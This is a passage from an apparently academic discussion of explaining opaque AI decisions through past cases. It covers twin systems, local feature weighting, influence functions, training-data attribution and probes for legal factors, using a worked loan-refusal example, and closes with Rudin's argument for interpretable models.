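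The method first creates artificial cases around the focus case. It copies the focus case, changes one feature, and gets the system's output for the altered copy. It changes a numerical feature by adding a controlled amount of noise and a categorical one by substituting another value. It repeats this for every feature until it has enough cases to model how the system behaves near the focus case.

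It then fits a linear model to the artificial cases, giving more weight to those closest to the focus case F. In other words, it looks for the constant a and the coefficients βᵢ that minimise

Σⱼ K(zⱼ, F) · (f(zⱼ) − a − Σᵢ βᵢ zⱼᵢ)²

Here zⱼ is an artificial case, zⱼᵢ is its value for feature i, f(zⱼ) is the system's output for it, and K is a number that shrinks as zⱼ gets further from F. The coefficient βᵢ estimates how fast the output changes with feature i near F.

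Nugent and Cunningham use a neural network that predicts blood alcohol to show why K matters. After someone stops drinking, their blood alcohol rises while the body absorbs the alcohol, reaches a peak and then falls. A straight line fitted to points on both sides of the peak could be almost flat, even if the level is changing quickly at the moment in question. Giving the closest points more weight produces a line close to the tangent to the curve at that moment.

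The absolute value of each coefficient becomes that feature's weight in a nearest-neighbour search of the original training data. The program prints the retrieved case beside the focus case, with a short text that ranks the features by importance and omits any whose coefficient falls below a threshold. The program also puts the differences between the two cases into the linear model and reports which of them raise or lower the output.

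In one example, the network predicts a blood alcohol reading of 26 for a 79 kg man who ate lunch and drank 9.9 units over 200 minutes. The program retrieves the case of a 70 kg man who also ate lunch, drank 9.6 units over 270 minutes and had a reading of 21. It ranks the amount drunk first, followed by duration, gender, weight and meal. It attributes the second man's reading being lower than the predicted 26 to his longer drinking time and the smaller amount he drank.

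Another example involves a man who had drunk nothing. The program lists the amount drunk as the only important feature and finds no significant differences between him and the man in the retrieved case, although their body weights differ by 4 kg. This is correct, because body weight has no effect on the blood alcohol of someone who has not been drinking. A single set of feature weights for the whole dataset could not have captured this.

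The program's treatment of weight elsewhere is harder to understand. In a third example, two men each drank 4.9 units in an hour, and according to the printed explanation, being 5 kg lighter raised the second man's reading. The explanation in the first example leaves out weight, although the second man was 9 kg lighter. Body weight should matter more after ten units than after five, because there is more alcohol to dilute. Readers cannot tell from the printed explanation whether the network was less sensitive to weight in the first example or the linear model missed the effect.

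### Reweighting the loan cases

Suppose the analyst applies this method to F's refusal. She finds that raising F's debt by 0.10 raises the system's refusal score by 0.045, that raising her income by 0.10 lowers it by 0.045, and that raising her job tenure by 0.10 lowers it by 0.010. The weights are therefore 0.45 for debt, 0.45 for income and 0.10 for job tenure.

| Case | Outcome | Squared distance from F, equal weights | Squared distance from F, system's weights |
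|---|---|---|---|
| A | refused | 0.165 | 0.01825 |
| B | granted | 0.090 | 0.0405 |
| C | refused | 0.095 | 0.041875 |

A moves from last place to first because its longer tenure now has little weight. C falls behind because its income is much higher than F's.

Changing the weights also changes the explanation, even though the lender's records stay the same. C suggested that high debt and short tenure led to the refusal. A shared F's low income and high debt but not her short tenure, so it suggests that income and debt led to the refusal and that tenure had little to do with it.

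A program that copies the outcome of the closest case would now match the system's decision on F. One match proves very little, but researchers have mainly tested this approach by measuring how often such matches occur over thousands of cases.

### Twin systems and feature contributions

Keane and Kenny (2019), in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, named this general arrangement a *twin system*, which pairs an opaque model, usually a neural network, with a case-based model that uses the same data. The network makes the predictions, and the case-based model explains them by using weights taken from the network to retrieve cases. Keane and Kenny checked 1,102 search results for such systems and found 34 papers describing 21 of them, the earliest from 1999. Many other programs combine networks with past cases, but most use the network to improve the case-based model's own predictions.

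Twin systems use either global weights, which are the same for every focus case, or local weights, which are specific to each one. A Korean group that built some of the first twins calculated global weights by setting one feature to zero in each training case and averaging the change in the network's output. Nugent and Cunningham's method uses local weights. The choice matters when a feature's importance varies between cases. If a lender's system uses job tenure only when debt is high, a global method gives tenure a middling weight for everyone, while a local method gives it a substantial weight for F and none for an applicant with little debt.

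The same two researchers proposed a further step in a companion paper. Kenny and Keane (2019), in *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning*, compare cases by their *feature contributions*, meaning the amount that each feature adds to the output. In a linear model, the contribution of feature i is its value times its weight:

cᵢ = wᵢ xᵢ

The twin then retrieves the past cases whose contributions are closest to those of the focus case. For a linear model this only changes the weights in the distance formula, since (wᵢFᵢ − wᵢXᵢ)² = wᵢ²(Fᵢ − Xᵢ)². With the loan weights, the order is still A, B, C.

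With a neural network, the same feature value can affect the score in one case and not in another. F and B both have a tenure of 0.20, so any method that compares feature values treats them as identical on tenure. But if the network uses tenure only when debt is high, F's short tenure contributed to her score and B's did not. Comparing contributions captures this difference because it reflects how the network treated both cases, while Nugent and Cunningham's weights describe the network only around the focus case.

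A network has no single weight for each input, so Kenny and Keane estimate each input's contribution with techniques that trace the output back through the layers. DeepLIFT performed best in their tests. It compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference input and divides the resulting difference in output among the inputs. This requires access to the network's internals, whereas Nugent and Cunningham's method needs only its outputs.

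### Retrieving medical images by internal representation

Medical image retrieval can compare scans by a diagnostic network's internal representation of them. Comparing pixels is not much use, because two chest X-rays of the same disease can differ at almost every pixel if one patient stood slightly to the left. Developers run every archived scan through the trained network, record how strongly each unit in one of the later layers responds, and store those numbers with the confirmed diagnosis. When a new scan arrives, the program computes its numbers and shows the doctor the archived scans whose numbers are closest.

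Keane and Kenny trace this technique to Rich Caruana and colleagues, who in 1999 explained a network's predictions of death from pneumonia by finding past patients who produced similar activity in its hidden layer. The technique compares patients using the network's learned representation instead of features chosen by a person, so two patients are close if the network responded to them in a similar way.

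But a network can respond to something without using it in the diagnosis. Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021), in *Twin Systems for DeepCBR*, note that most methods of this kind compare raw activations, whereas twin systems multiply each activation by the weight of its connection to the predicted class. Suppose a skin-cancer network has one unit that responds to irregular borders, with a connection weight of 2.0 to "malignant", and another that responds to body hair, with a weight of 0.1. (Real units rarely have such tidy meanings.)

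| Image | Border unit | Hair unit | Squared distance, activations | Squared distance, contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New lesion | 0.8 | 0.9 | – | – |
| X | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.0064 |
| Y | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

Comparing raw activations makes Y closer to the new image because it has as much hair. Comparing contributions makes X closer because its border is as irregular as the new image's, and hair hardly affects the diagnosis. X is the better precedent if the purpose is to represent the network's reasoning.

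Which past cases count as similar also depends on the layer used to compare them. In *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Boström and colleagues (2025) retrieved training images using each of the 20 convolutional layers of a network trained on everyday objects. For a photograph of a blue car on a white background, the earliest layers returned images with similar colours and textures, the middle layers returned cars with similar bonnets and headlights, and the last layers returned vehicles that sometimes looked quite unlike the original. Each layer contains the network's own representation of the photograph, so deciding to show images the network treats as similar does not settle which ones to show, and the same would be true of scans shown to a radiologist.

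### How closely twins match their networks

Kenny and Keane tested the different weightings by measuring how closely each twin agreed with its network on test cases. They used seven tabular datasets, including one on credit default.

| Data | Equal weights | Global weights (Korean method) | Nugent and Cunningham's method | Contributions (DeepLIFT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit default | 0.971 | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.990 |
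| Breast cancer | 0.895 | 0.877 | 0.930 | 0.983 |
| Nursery applications | 0.790 | 0.966 | 0.878 | 1.000 |
| Connect-4 positions | 0.812 | 0.849 | 0.834 | 1.000 |
| Mean of all seven datasets | 0.911 | 0.944 | 0.933 | 0.990 |

Contributions did best on average. Nugent and Cunningham's method beat equal weights but did slightly worse than the simpler global method, despite adapting its weights to each case. On image data, contributions raised average agreement from 0.849 with raw activations to 0.996. The largest gain, from 0.705 to 0.984, was on a test that used a 572-layer network to extract the features.

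On the credit data, equal weights, which use no information about the network, agreed with it 97.1% of the time, almost as often as the best weights. A score of 0.99 is therefore weak evidence that a twin has found the network's reasons for refusing credit. Kenny and Keane also removed the training cases that the network misclassified, so every remaining label matched the network's prediction. They say agreement was lower with those cases left in, though the ranking of the methods hardly changed.

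*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) describes a problem with testing SHAP, a popular technique that divides a model's output among its features so that the shares add up exactly to the output minus an average. A test can't show whether SHAP divided the outputs correctly if it adds up the shares for each neighbouring case and averages the totals to predict the output for a new case. Each total is just the model's output for that neighbour minus the average, so the test averages the model's own predictions, however SHAP divided them.

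Kenny and Keane instead find neighbours by comparing the separate contributions and let those neighbours vote, but a related worry applies. With more than two classes, they calculate each case's contributions towards the class the network predicted for it, so the contributions already contain information about that prediction. Cases with similar contributions will tend to have the same predicted class even if the technique has misjudged how much each feature contributed. Some of the near-perfect agreement may therefore come from the way they built the twin.

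Dong and colleagues measured accuracy instead of agreement with the network. On handwritten digits, a vote among the nearest training images was more accurate than the original network at every layer but one. This result is awkward for the view that neighbours represent the network's reasoning, because the vote can only be more accurate if it sometimes disagrees with the network.

In *NObSP*, Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez (2026) calculated contributions another way and compared them with activations on images from 200 classes. For each of 10,000 test images, they retrieved the eight nearest of 100,000 training images. The average share of neighbours from the test image's class was 0.654 with activations and 0.713 with contributions. For one photograph of a camel, contributions retrieved only camels, while activations also retrieved elephants in similar scenery.

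The network also classified a picket fence as a space heater, with 0.90 confidence. Searching by contributions retrieved four space heaters with grids resembling the slats of the fence. Searching by activations retrieved neighbours that included two real picket fences. The heaters probably give a better idea of why the network made the mistake, but the fences are more likely to alert someone to it. Caicedo and colleagues conclude that contribution-based retrieval can reinforce confident errors and recommend using both kinds of neighbour when auditing a system.

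In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, Ford and Keane (2025) tried to make a twin's examples easier for non-experts to use. They worked with handwritten digits in the southern Indian script Kannada, and chose training images that looked typical of the predicted class in the regions that mattered to the network. These images helped people spot errors. They were closer to the typical digit than an ordinary twin's neighbours were (an average distance of 4.14 instead of 5.55), but further from the image being explained (6.87 instead of 4.92). The ranking formula compares each candidate with the typical digit rather than with the image being explained, so the examples show how the network represents a class better than they show why it assigned this image to that class.

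### Choosing cases near the boundary and showing what counts against them

Retrieval weights measure how much a difference between two applicants matters, but not which applicant it favors. A refused applicant with 0.10 more debt than F and one with 0.10 less are equally distant from her, but by a fortiori reasoning the one with less debt is the more persuasive precedent for refusing her.

Dónal Doyle and colleagues built a retrieval method around this point, which Bridge and Cummins describe. Instead of the nearest case, it looks for one with the same outcome that lies between the focus case and the *decision boundary*, where the outcome changes. It scores each past case X that has the same outcome as the focus case F by

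Σᵢ wᵢ eᵢ(X, F) / Σᵢ wᵢ

where eᵢ is how much the difference on feature i helps the explanation, according to an expert. In the drink-driving example, a precedent who drank a little less than the person being judged gets a high score on that feature. One who drank more, or so much less that the comparison is remote, gets a low score. In an early test, an expert preferred this method's choice to the nearest neighbour in eight of nine cases. The exception was a nearest neighbour identical to the focus case.

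The expert has to define a separate eᵢ for every combination of feature and outcome. Bridge and Cummins avoid this work by using the nearest case with the opposite outcome as a marker for the far side of the boundary. Their simplest version takes the cases with the same outcome as the focus case and picks the one most similar to this marker. A stricter version also requires the chosen case to be closer to the focus case than the marker is.

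In the loan records the marker is B, the only approval. With equal weights, C is the refused case closest to B, at a squared distance of 0.215 against 0.225 for A. Neither A nor C is closer to F than B is, so no case passes the stricter test and the method falls back on the nearest refusal. With the system's weights, A is closer to B (0.045 against 0.096) and passes the stricter test. A is also the precedent that forced F's refusal in the a fortiori method.

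Bridge and Cummins were explaining a case-based classifier, whose decision boundary depends on the outcomes recorded in its case base. Explaining an opaque system requires that system's own boundary, so the analyst should run the past cases through the system and use its outputs instead of the recorded outcomes.

Even a well-chosen precedent can mislead if the reader assumes that everything in it supported the outcome. Someone who sees C cited as a past refusal might think that an income of 0.70 counted against C, when it was a reason to grant the loan. David McSherry's program ProCon shows the user which features support a prediction and which oppose it, as Gates and Leake explain in *Evaluating CBR Explanation Capabilities*. It uses a naive Bayes model, which treats each feature as separate evidence. Roughly, a feature value supports refusal if it is more common among refused applicants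 than among successful ones.

ProCon builds this model from the entire training set. Nugent and Cunningham therefore doubt that it describes the system well around a particular case, and they repeat Sørmo and Cassens's criticism that it can miss interactions between features. The signs of Nugent and Cunningham's local coefficients give the same kind of information for the focus case alone. By the analyst's coefficients, C's higher income lowered its refusal score by 0.135 compared with F, its slightly higher debt raised it by 0.0225, and its slightly longer tenure lowered it by 0.005. In total, C scored 0.1175 below F and was still refused.

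The same calculation puts A only 0.085 below F. C was therefore nearer to approval than A, even though A is the more similar case and a weaker candidate for refusal than F on every feature. So the most similar case is not always the most marginal one, and showing both, with the effect of each difference, would be more informative than having the program choose one. Nugent, Cunningham and Doyle later took a step in this direction. According to Gates and Leake, their program added a second case as a counterexample whenever its confidence fell below a threshold.

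### Weights as approximations

The weights are themselves an explanation of the system, and usually an approximate one. LIME, a widely used technique, perturbs the input and fits a local linear model, much as Nugent and Cunningham did. A 2025 review, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, points out that LIME's explanations may not be faithful to the original system because they describe the linear model. Nugent and Cunningham hoped that cases would avoid the trade-off between accuracy and readability, but the linear model that selects the cases has the same trade-off. It may be harder to notice there, because the reader sees a real applicant with a real outcome even if the weights that selected that applicant are wrong.

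Small errors in the weights can change the explanation. When income and debt have equal weights, A is the nearest refused case only if tenure has less than about 22% of the total weight. An analyst who estimated tenure's weight at 0.25 instead of 0.10 would retrieve C and again attribute the refusal to debt and short tenure.

A linear model that fits reasonably well may still have unreliable coefficients. *φ-Table* (2025) reports 20 repetitions of a test in which simple linear models imitated black-box models on several datasets. The fit was moderate for both California house prices and aircraft wing noise, but the coefficients were stable for wing noise and varied more for house prices than on any other dataset. Reporting only how well the linear model fits therefore does not show that repeating the exercise would produce the same weights or the same precedents.

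The contributions assigned to features can add up to a model's output and still be wrong individually. Caicedo and colleagues tested three techniques on data from a formula they had written, so they knew each feature's true effect. The contributions from two established techniques, KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients, added up exactly to the model's output, but their accuracy on the individual effects was 0.966 and 0.922, where 1 is perfect. The team's own technique scored 0.989, although its contributions did not quite add up to the output.

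Defenders of the approach make the good point that every retrieval method uses some weighting. Equal weights are an assumption about what matters, and they use no evidence about the system. Weights estimated from the system can be imperfect and still be a better guide to its behaviour. The analyst can also check the estimate by generating new artificial cases near F, comparing the linear model's predictions with the system's answers, and refitting the model several times to see whether the same precedent comes back. None of this requires the linear model to be accurate far from F.

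A unit's contribution can be calculated without approximation in the final layer of most classification networks, because that layer is linear. The unit's activation times its connection weight is exactly what it adds to the score of the predicted class. But these internal units may not correspond to anything a doctor or loan applicant would recognise, so someone still has to look at the retrieved cases and guess what they have in common. Dong and colleagues did this by eye when they noticed that six of the ten cars retrieved from one layer were blue, and inferred that colour mattered less to the network than shape.

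In 2019 Kenny and Keane described twins as "much closer to justification than transparency". Two years later, Keane and colleagues took the twin's ability to mimic the network as credible evidence that it had captured the network's decision-making process. The earlier description is safer. High agreement and similar contributions support the claim that the network treats certain cases alike, which is more than AF-CBA can offer, but they do not show that those cases played any part in the decision. An ordinary neural network does not look up past cases when it classifies a new one, and deleting the nearest case from its training data might leave its output unchanged.

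## The view that only causal evidence explains a decision

Supporters of a stricter view hold that an explanation must cite something that made a difference to the output. If the lender could delete applicant A's file, retrain its system and still refuse F, they would conclude that A does not explain the refusal, however much A resembles F and however carefully an analyst chose the retrieval weights.

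Methods that retrieve similar cases often assume that the training examples most similar to a test example had the greatest influence on the prediction. Pang and colleagues (2025) state this assumption in *Large Language Model Sourcing*. Researchers can check it, and it often fails.

If the lender's system is an ordinary neural network, A's file can have affected F's refusal only by helping to set the network's parameters during training. The causal question about A is therefore about how the model was trained. An analyst who wants to know which facts in F's own file led to the refusal is asking a different causal question, and can answer it by changing those facts and running the system again.

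### How influence functions work

*Training influence* is how much a system's output would change if its developers removed or reweighted a training example. The direct way to measure it is to remove the example, retrain the system and compare the outputs. A lender that trained its system on 100,000 past loans would have to retrain it 100,000 times to measure the influence of each loan this way.

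Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a shortcut from statistics. They calculate what would happen if a training example z counted very slightly more during training. Its influence on the model's loss for the focus case F is

I(z, F) = −∇L(F)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The loss L measures how badly the model does on a case. The gradient ∇L shows how that loss changes with each of the model's parameters. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss and describes how sharply that loss curves in each direction.

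It is easiest to read the formula from right to left:

- **∇L(z)** measures how hard the training example pulls on the parameters. An example that the model already fits well hardly pulls at all, while an outlier or a mislabelled case can pull hard.
- **H⁻¹** converts the pull into movement. If many other training examples constrain the parameters in that direction, they barely move. If few do, the same pull moves them a long way.
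- **∇L(F)** measures how much that movement matters for the focus case.

The minus sign is needed because training moves the parameters in the direction that reduces z's loss. In *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) call z harmful if the result is positive, meaning that giving z more weight would increase the loss on F, and helpful if the result is negative, meaning that more weight would reduce that loss. With n training examples, removing one changes its weight by −1/n, so removal changes F's loss by an estimated −I/n.

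An example is "helpful" here if it moves the model toward whichever answer the analyst used to calculate the loss. To explain a refusal, the analyst should use the system's own output, whether or not it was correct. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) does this and reverses the sign, so a positive score means that removing the example would make the model less confident in its prediction. In F's case, the past loans with high positive scores would be those that made the system more confident about refusing her.

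### When the nearest case has no influence

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) describes a small linear model in which a single training example is responsible for an entire prediction. To adapt the example to lending, suppose a lender predicts its loss on a loan from two features, debt and missed payments, whose sum is the true loss. The lender fits a ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large coefficients (set to 1 here), to three past borrowers. The model predicts a loss of 0.94 for applicant T, who has no debt and one missed payment.

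| Past borrower | Debt | Missed payments | Loss | Squared distance from T | Prediction for T without this borrower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.94 |
| R | 2 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 0.94 |
| Q | 0 | 4 | 4 | 9 | 0 |

P is the borrower most similar to T but has no influence on her prediction. T has no debt, so her prediction depends only on the coefficient for missed payments, which the model learned entirely from Q. In the formula, P's gradient involves only the debt coefficient and T's gradient involves only the missed-payments coefficient, so their product is zero.

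Using the model's own coefficients would not fix this. They are 0.81 for debt and 0.94 for missed payments, and a twin system that compared feature contributions would still retrieve P.

Koh and Liang found similar mismatches in real data. When they trained a model to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, some training images of 7s made it less likely to recognise another 7. They also trained two classifiers on 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish and chose a photograph of a fish that both classified correctly. For the first classifier, a support vector machine working on raw pixels, the most influential training images were close to the test photograph, and nearby fish mostly helped while nearby dogs mostly hurt. For the second, a neural network with only its top layer retrained, influence depended much less on distance in pixels, and some of the most helpful training images were dogs. Showing the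 nearest fish would have been a fair account of how the first classifier learned to recognise the photograph but a poor account of how the second did.

*LoRIF* (2026) tests the same distinction in language models. It trains the model for one more step on the retrieved examples and checks whether the answer becomes more probable. Examples with internal representations similar to the query's looked related to it but did not necessarily make the answer more probable. Gradient-based methods did better on this test.

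### How far to trust the estimates

The loan example also shows a weakness in the formula. It estimates that removing Q would lower T's prediction by about 0.055, to 0.89, but the prediction would actually fall to zero. The formula identifies the right borrower but underestimates the effect by a factor of 17, because it describes the effect of a tiny change in weight, and removing the only borrower who ever missed a payment is a large one.

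The estimate is more accurate when no single example matters so much. Koh and Liang compared their estimates with the results of retraining on handwritten digits. The two matched closely for a simple linear classifier and had a correlation of 0.86 for a small neural network that had not finished training. Results for larger networks are less encouraging. The derivation assumes that training reached a unique minimum of the loss, which rarely happens in deep learning, and Zhu and Cangelosi cite studies that found discrepancies between the estimates and retraining. The Hessian also has a row and a column for every parameter, so a model with a million parameters would need a matrix with a trillion entries, and in practice everyone approximates it. For large language models, *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects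 of changing the data.

A further complication is that training twice on the same data usually produces two different models, because networks start from random parameters and process their training examples in random order. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that influence should therefore describe a change in the distribution of outputs over many training runs. An example can shift the average output, change how much the outputs vary, or both. In one of their small regression problems, removing one data point changed the average prediction most. Removing a different point had only a modest effect on the average but made the predictions vary much more from run to run, so a method that measured only averages would have missed the second point.

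Mlodozeniec and colleagues also offer an explanation for some of the poor results in retraining tests. Removing one example from a large dataset changes the distribution only slightly, and the difference between two random training runs can easily hide the change. They describe the test as "not broken, just noisy". They also prove that, under certain conditions, the influence formula gives the long-run result of tracking an example's effect through every step of training, even when the loss has many minima. This justifies using the formula for neural networks better than the original derivation did.

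It is less clear what F can learn from a distribution over training runs. Suppose that 55% of training runs on the lender's data would produce a model that refuses her, and that without A's file the figure would be 54%. One particular model refused her, and neither number explains why it did. But the 55% would be well worth knowing, because it would mean that another training run would have been almost as likely to approve her as to refuse her. She could not learn this from a list of similar refused applicants.

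Finally, removing cases one at a time can understate their influence when several support the same lesson. If the lender's data contained two identical copies of borrower Q, removing one would lower T's prediction only from 0.97 to 0.94, while removing both would lower it to zero. In a real archive, hundreds of refused applicants with high debts could make each other redundant in the same way, even though the system had learned from them collectively to refuse high debts. Measuring the influence of groups could address this, but most methods just add up the individual scores. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, point out that adding scores ignores interactions between examples and overcounts near-duplicates.

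They propose measuring how much more uncertain the model would be about the focus case if a group of examples were missing. This gives more credit to examples that reduce the model's uncertainty and less to outliers and labelling errors, which standard influence scores tend to favour. But for a single example, their score has no sign, so F could learn from it that a past loan mattered to her decision but not whether it counted for or against her.

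### From influential examples to influential features

Identifying an influential past case does not by itself show which of its features mattered, though an analyst can sometimes find out. Koh and Liang demonstrated this with a model that predicted whether diabetic patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The data covered 20,000 patients, with 127 features for each. Of the 24 children under ten, three had been readmitted. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the 21 children who had not been readmitted, leaving four children, three of whom had been. The model then misclassified many children in the test data.

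Koh and Liang used influence scores to trace the error to particular past cases and then to a factor, being a child. For one misclassified child, the four children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients. Koh and Liang then calculated how changing each feature of those four patients would alter their influence, and changing the feature for being a child had by far the largest effect. The model's coefficients did not reveal the problem, since 14 other features had larger ones.

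Bacha and George do something similar with images. They first score how strongly a training image affects a prediction, then work out which of the image's pixels the score depends on. In one test, the training photograph contained both a person and a dog. The person's region mattered most when the model classified a new picture of a person, and the dog's region mattered most for a new picture of a dog. Applied to loans, this kind of method might show that a past file influenced F's refusal through its debt figure and not its job tenure.

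Their score, however, measures only whether the gradients of the two images point in the same direction, and leaves out the Hessian used in the full influence function. Bacha and George chose it because it takes little compute and because, in an earlier comparison, it was the best at picking examples that make sense to people. The second reason has more to do with plausibility than with causation.

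*Concept Influence* (2026) criticizes standard methods for often picking out training texts that merely share words with the query. Its method looks for texts that influenced a direction in the model's internal activity that represents a concept people can interpret, rather than texts that influenced one answer. The result is closer to a factor, provided the analyst has identified the right direction.

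### What Steerling-8B's training examples show

Developers of large models have a strong incentive to show similar training examples instead of influential ones, because finding similar ones takes much less computation. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) are unusually open about the difference in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, their report on Guide Labs' language model Steerling-8B. They describe a feature that shows users training passages related to the model's output. Under the heading "Similarity not causation", they say that they do not claim these passages influenced the output. Measuring that influence would mean estimating how retraining without the passages would change the output, and they consider this calculation intractable at their scale.

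They set a more modest condition for the feature to be meaningful. Similarity must reflect the model's own representation, not an outside measure. They say this holds automatically if the same encoder both finds the passages and feeds into the prediction. But in the system they built, a different model produced the stored representations of the roughly 11 billion training passages. To search them, Steerling-8B summarises its output as 4,096 numbers, and a small network converts these into the 1,024 numbers that the other model uses. The results therefore depend partly on how the other model represents text and on how well the conversion works.

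Madsen and colleagues also report that the search finds the right passage among its top ten results 96.8% of the time. Each query in that test was a passage from the index, and the right result was that same passage. The figure shows that the compressed index works well as a search engine, but it is not evidence of which passages shaped an answer.

Their terminology is less careful than their disclaimer. They call the feature "training data attribution" and in one place introduce it as finding the "most influential" examples, but they also describe it as a scalable proxy for influence. A user who sees a list of sources beside an answer could easily assume that the answer came from those sources.

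### Legal factors inside language models

Causal evidence could also come from inside the trained model. If a system for predicting court decisions had internal signals for the factors lawyers argue about, researchers could test whether those signals drive its predictions. Zhang and Ashley took a first step in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (2026), looking for all 26 CATO factors in three small open models: Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2 2B. Kevin Ashley, the second author, also helped create HYPO and CATO.

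Real court opinions usually involve several factors, so Zhang and Ashley used a language model to write short passages that each illustrated one factor. One passage, for the factor "no security measures", describes a biotech company that kept its specifications on a shared drive with no access controls. A second language model labelled the passages and a third settled disagreements. This produced 6,992 passages with a factor and 901 without one. People who checked 220 of the passages without seeing the labels agreed with the models on 217.

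Zhang and Ashley then ran the passages through the three models and recorded the activations at three depths. For each factor they trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts from the activations alone whether the factor is present. They scored the probes by AUC, which is the probability that a probe ranks a random passage with the factor above a random passage without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. On passages not used in training, the best probes scored at least 0.998 for every factor in every model.

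They also tested whether a few internal features were enough. A sparse autoencoder represents a model's activations as a combination of many learned features, only a few of which are active at a time. The table gives the average AUC across the 26 factors at each model's middle depth.

| Features available to the classifier | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five chosen at random | 0.551 | 0.534 | 0.578 |
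| The single best | 0.944 | 0.954 | 0.950 |
| The best five | 0.986 | 0.988 | 0.986 |

Some features were the best predictor of two factors. In Qwen3-1.7B, for example, the same feature best predicted both that a competitor could have reverse-engineered the product and that the defendant had done so, which CATO treats as separate factors.

These results show that the activations contain information about the factors, but not that the models use it. Similarly, a loan file might contain the applicant's phone number, but that wouldn't be evidence that the lender considered it. Madsen and colleagues make the same general point that a probe can be perfectly accurate even if the model doesn't use the information the probe detects. Zhang and Ashley's models also made no legal decisions in this experiment. They only processed the passages, so there was no outcome for the factors to explain.

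The probes may also have detected wording rather than legal factors. Zhang and Ashley trained another classifier on only the words and adjacent word pairs in each passage, and it also scored nearly perfectly. A passage about missing security measures probably contains phrases like "no access controls", and a probe could succeed by detecting traces of those phrases. Almost any system that preserved the wording would pass such a test, whether or not it represented the legal idea. Zhang and Ashley acknowledge that their probes do not separate the factors from the words that express them. They suggest testing passages that change the legal facts but not the wording, for example by having someone other than the plaintiff take the security measures. They also propose suppressing or amplifying a feature to see whether the model's output changes, which would be causal evidence.

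Steerling-8B provides stronger internal evidence because its designers built the concepts into the calculation. Before it predicts a word, the model rewrites its internal state as a sum of contributions from over 33,000 labelled concepts, a larger number of unlabelled ones and a remainder. The last step is linear, so each candidate word's score divides exactly into these parts. But the labels can be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. Similarly, a lender's model could have a concept labelled "debt" that also carried information about postcodes. An explanation based on that concept would give the correct size for its contribution but wrongly attribute all of it to debt.

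### The case against requiring causal evidence

Defenders of case-based explanation can object that hardly anyone affected by a decision could meet this standard. Calculating influence requires the training data and the model's gradients, but F has only her own file and a letter. AF-CBA requires only past cases, their outcomes and the tendency of each feature. If only causal evidence counts as an explanation, in practice only the lender can explain its decisions.

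Measuring influence also identifies examples, from which someone still has to infer the factors. This may be harder than with similar cases, because an influential case need not have anything obvious in common with the focus case. For example, it is much harder to guess how a photograph of a dog helped a network to recognise a fish than to guess what two refused applicants with high debts share.

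The person affected may not be able to make sense of the results. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) comments on the training examples that several methods retrieved for particular outputs of a language model. Some examples were plainly connected to the output, such as those with almost the same wording as the model's refusal of a request. Others had no apparent relation to it. Some of these came from a method that compares internal representations, so the problem also affects retrieval by similarity when similarity is measured inside the model.

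These objections are strongest when an explanation is meant to give an applicant reasons she can understand and dispute, and they matter less when it is meant to find faults in a system. Koh and Liang deliberately mislabelled 10% of the emails used to train a spam filter and simulated a person checking them one at a time. Checking the most influential emails first repaired the data faster than checking them at random or starting with those the filter fitted worst. If F's refusal depended on a few mislabelled loans, this kind of search could find them, while a well-matched precedent might hide the problem by making the refusal look normal. But only someone with access to the lender's data and model could do the search, and F would have to rely on them to tell her what they found.

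## The view that the case-based method should make the decision itself

If the lender had decided F's application by comparing it with past cases, she would not have to rely on the lender's engineers to search the training data. The precedents would be part of the decision, and an explanation would only have to report them. Supporters of this view would replace the opaque system instead of explaining it, at least where its decisions can do serious harm.

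### Rudin's argument

The best-known argument for replacing the opaque model is Rudin's (2018) *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Rudin defines an explanation as a second, simpler model that reproduces most of an opaque model's behaviour. If the two models always agreed, the organisation could use the simpler one and discard the opaque one, but any disagreement will mislead someone. A simpler model that agrees with the opaque one on 90% of decisions gives a wrong account of one in ten, and the people affected cannot tell whether theirs is one of them.

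A stand-in model can agree almost perfectly with the original and still use different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict reoffending. Race correlates with age and criminal history, so a stand-in that uses race could predict the scores well even if COMPAS ignores race. Rudin thinks journalists at ProPublica overlooked this when they fitted a linear model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race.

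Organisations often accept opaque models because they expect them to be more accurate. Rudin disputes this for tabular data with meaningful features. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, but on data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules about age, sex and prior offences was about as accurate. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition to build an opaque model of loan defaults and then explain it. According to Rudin, interpretable models performed just as well on that data. Rudin conjectures that this is because many different models usually fit a limited dataset about equally well, and a large enough collection of good models probably includes an interpretable one, though someone still has to find it.

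The argument is strong against stand-in models but does not cover every explanation. The lender can tell F with complete accuracy that its system would have approved her with a debt of 0.30, yet nobody could use that statement to decide other applications. Rudin separately objects to such statements because the smallest change may be different for different people.

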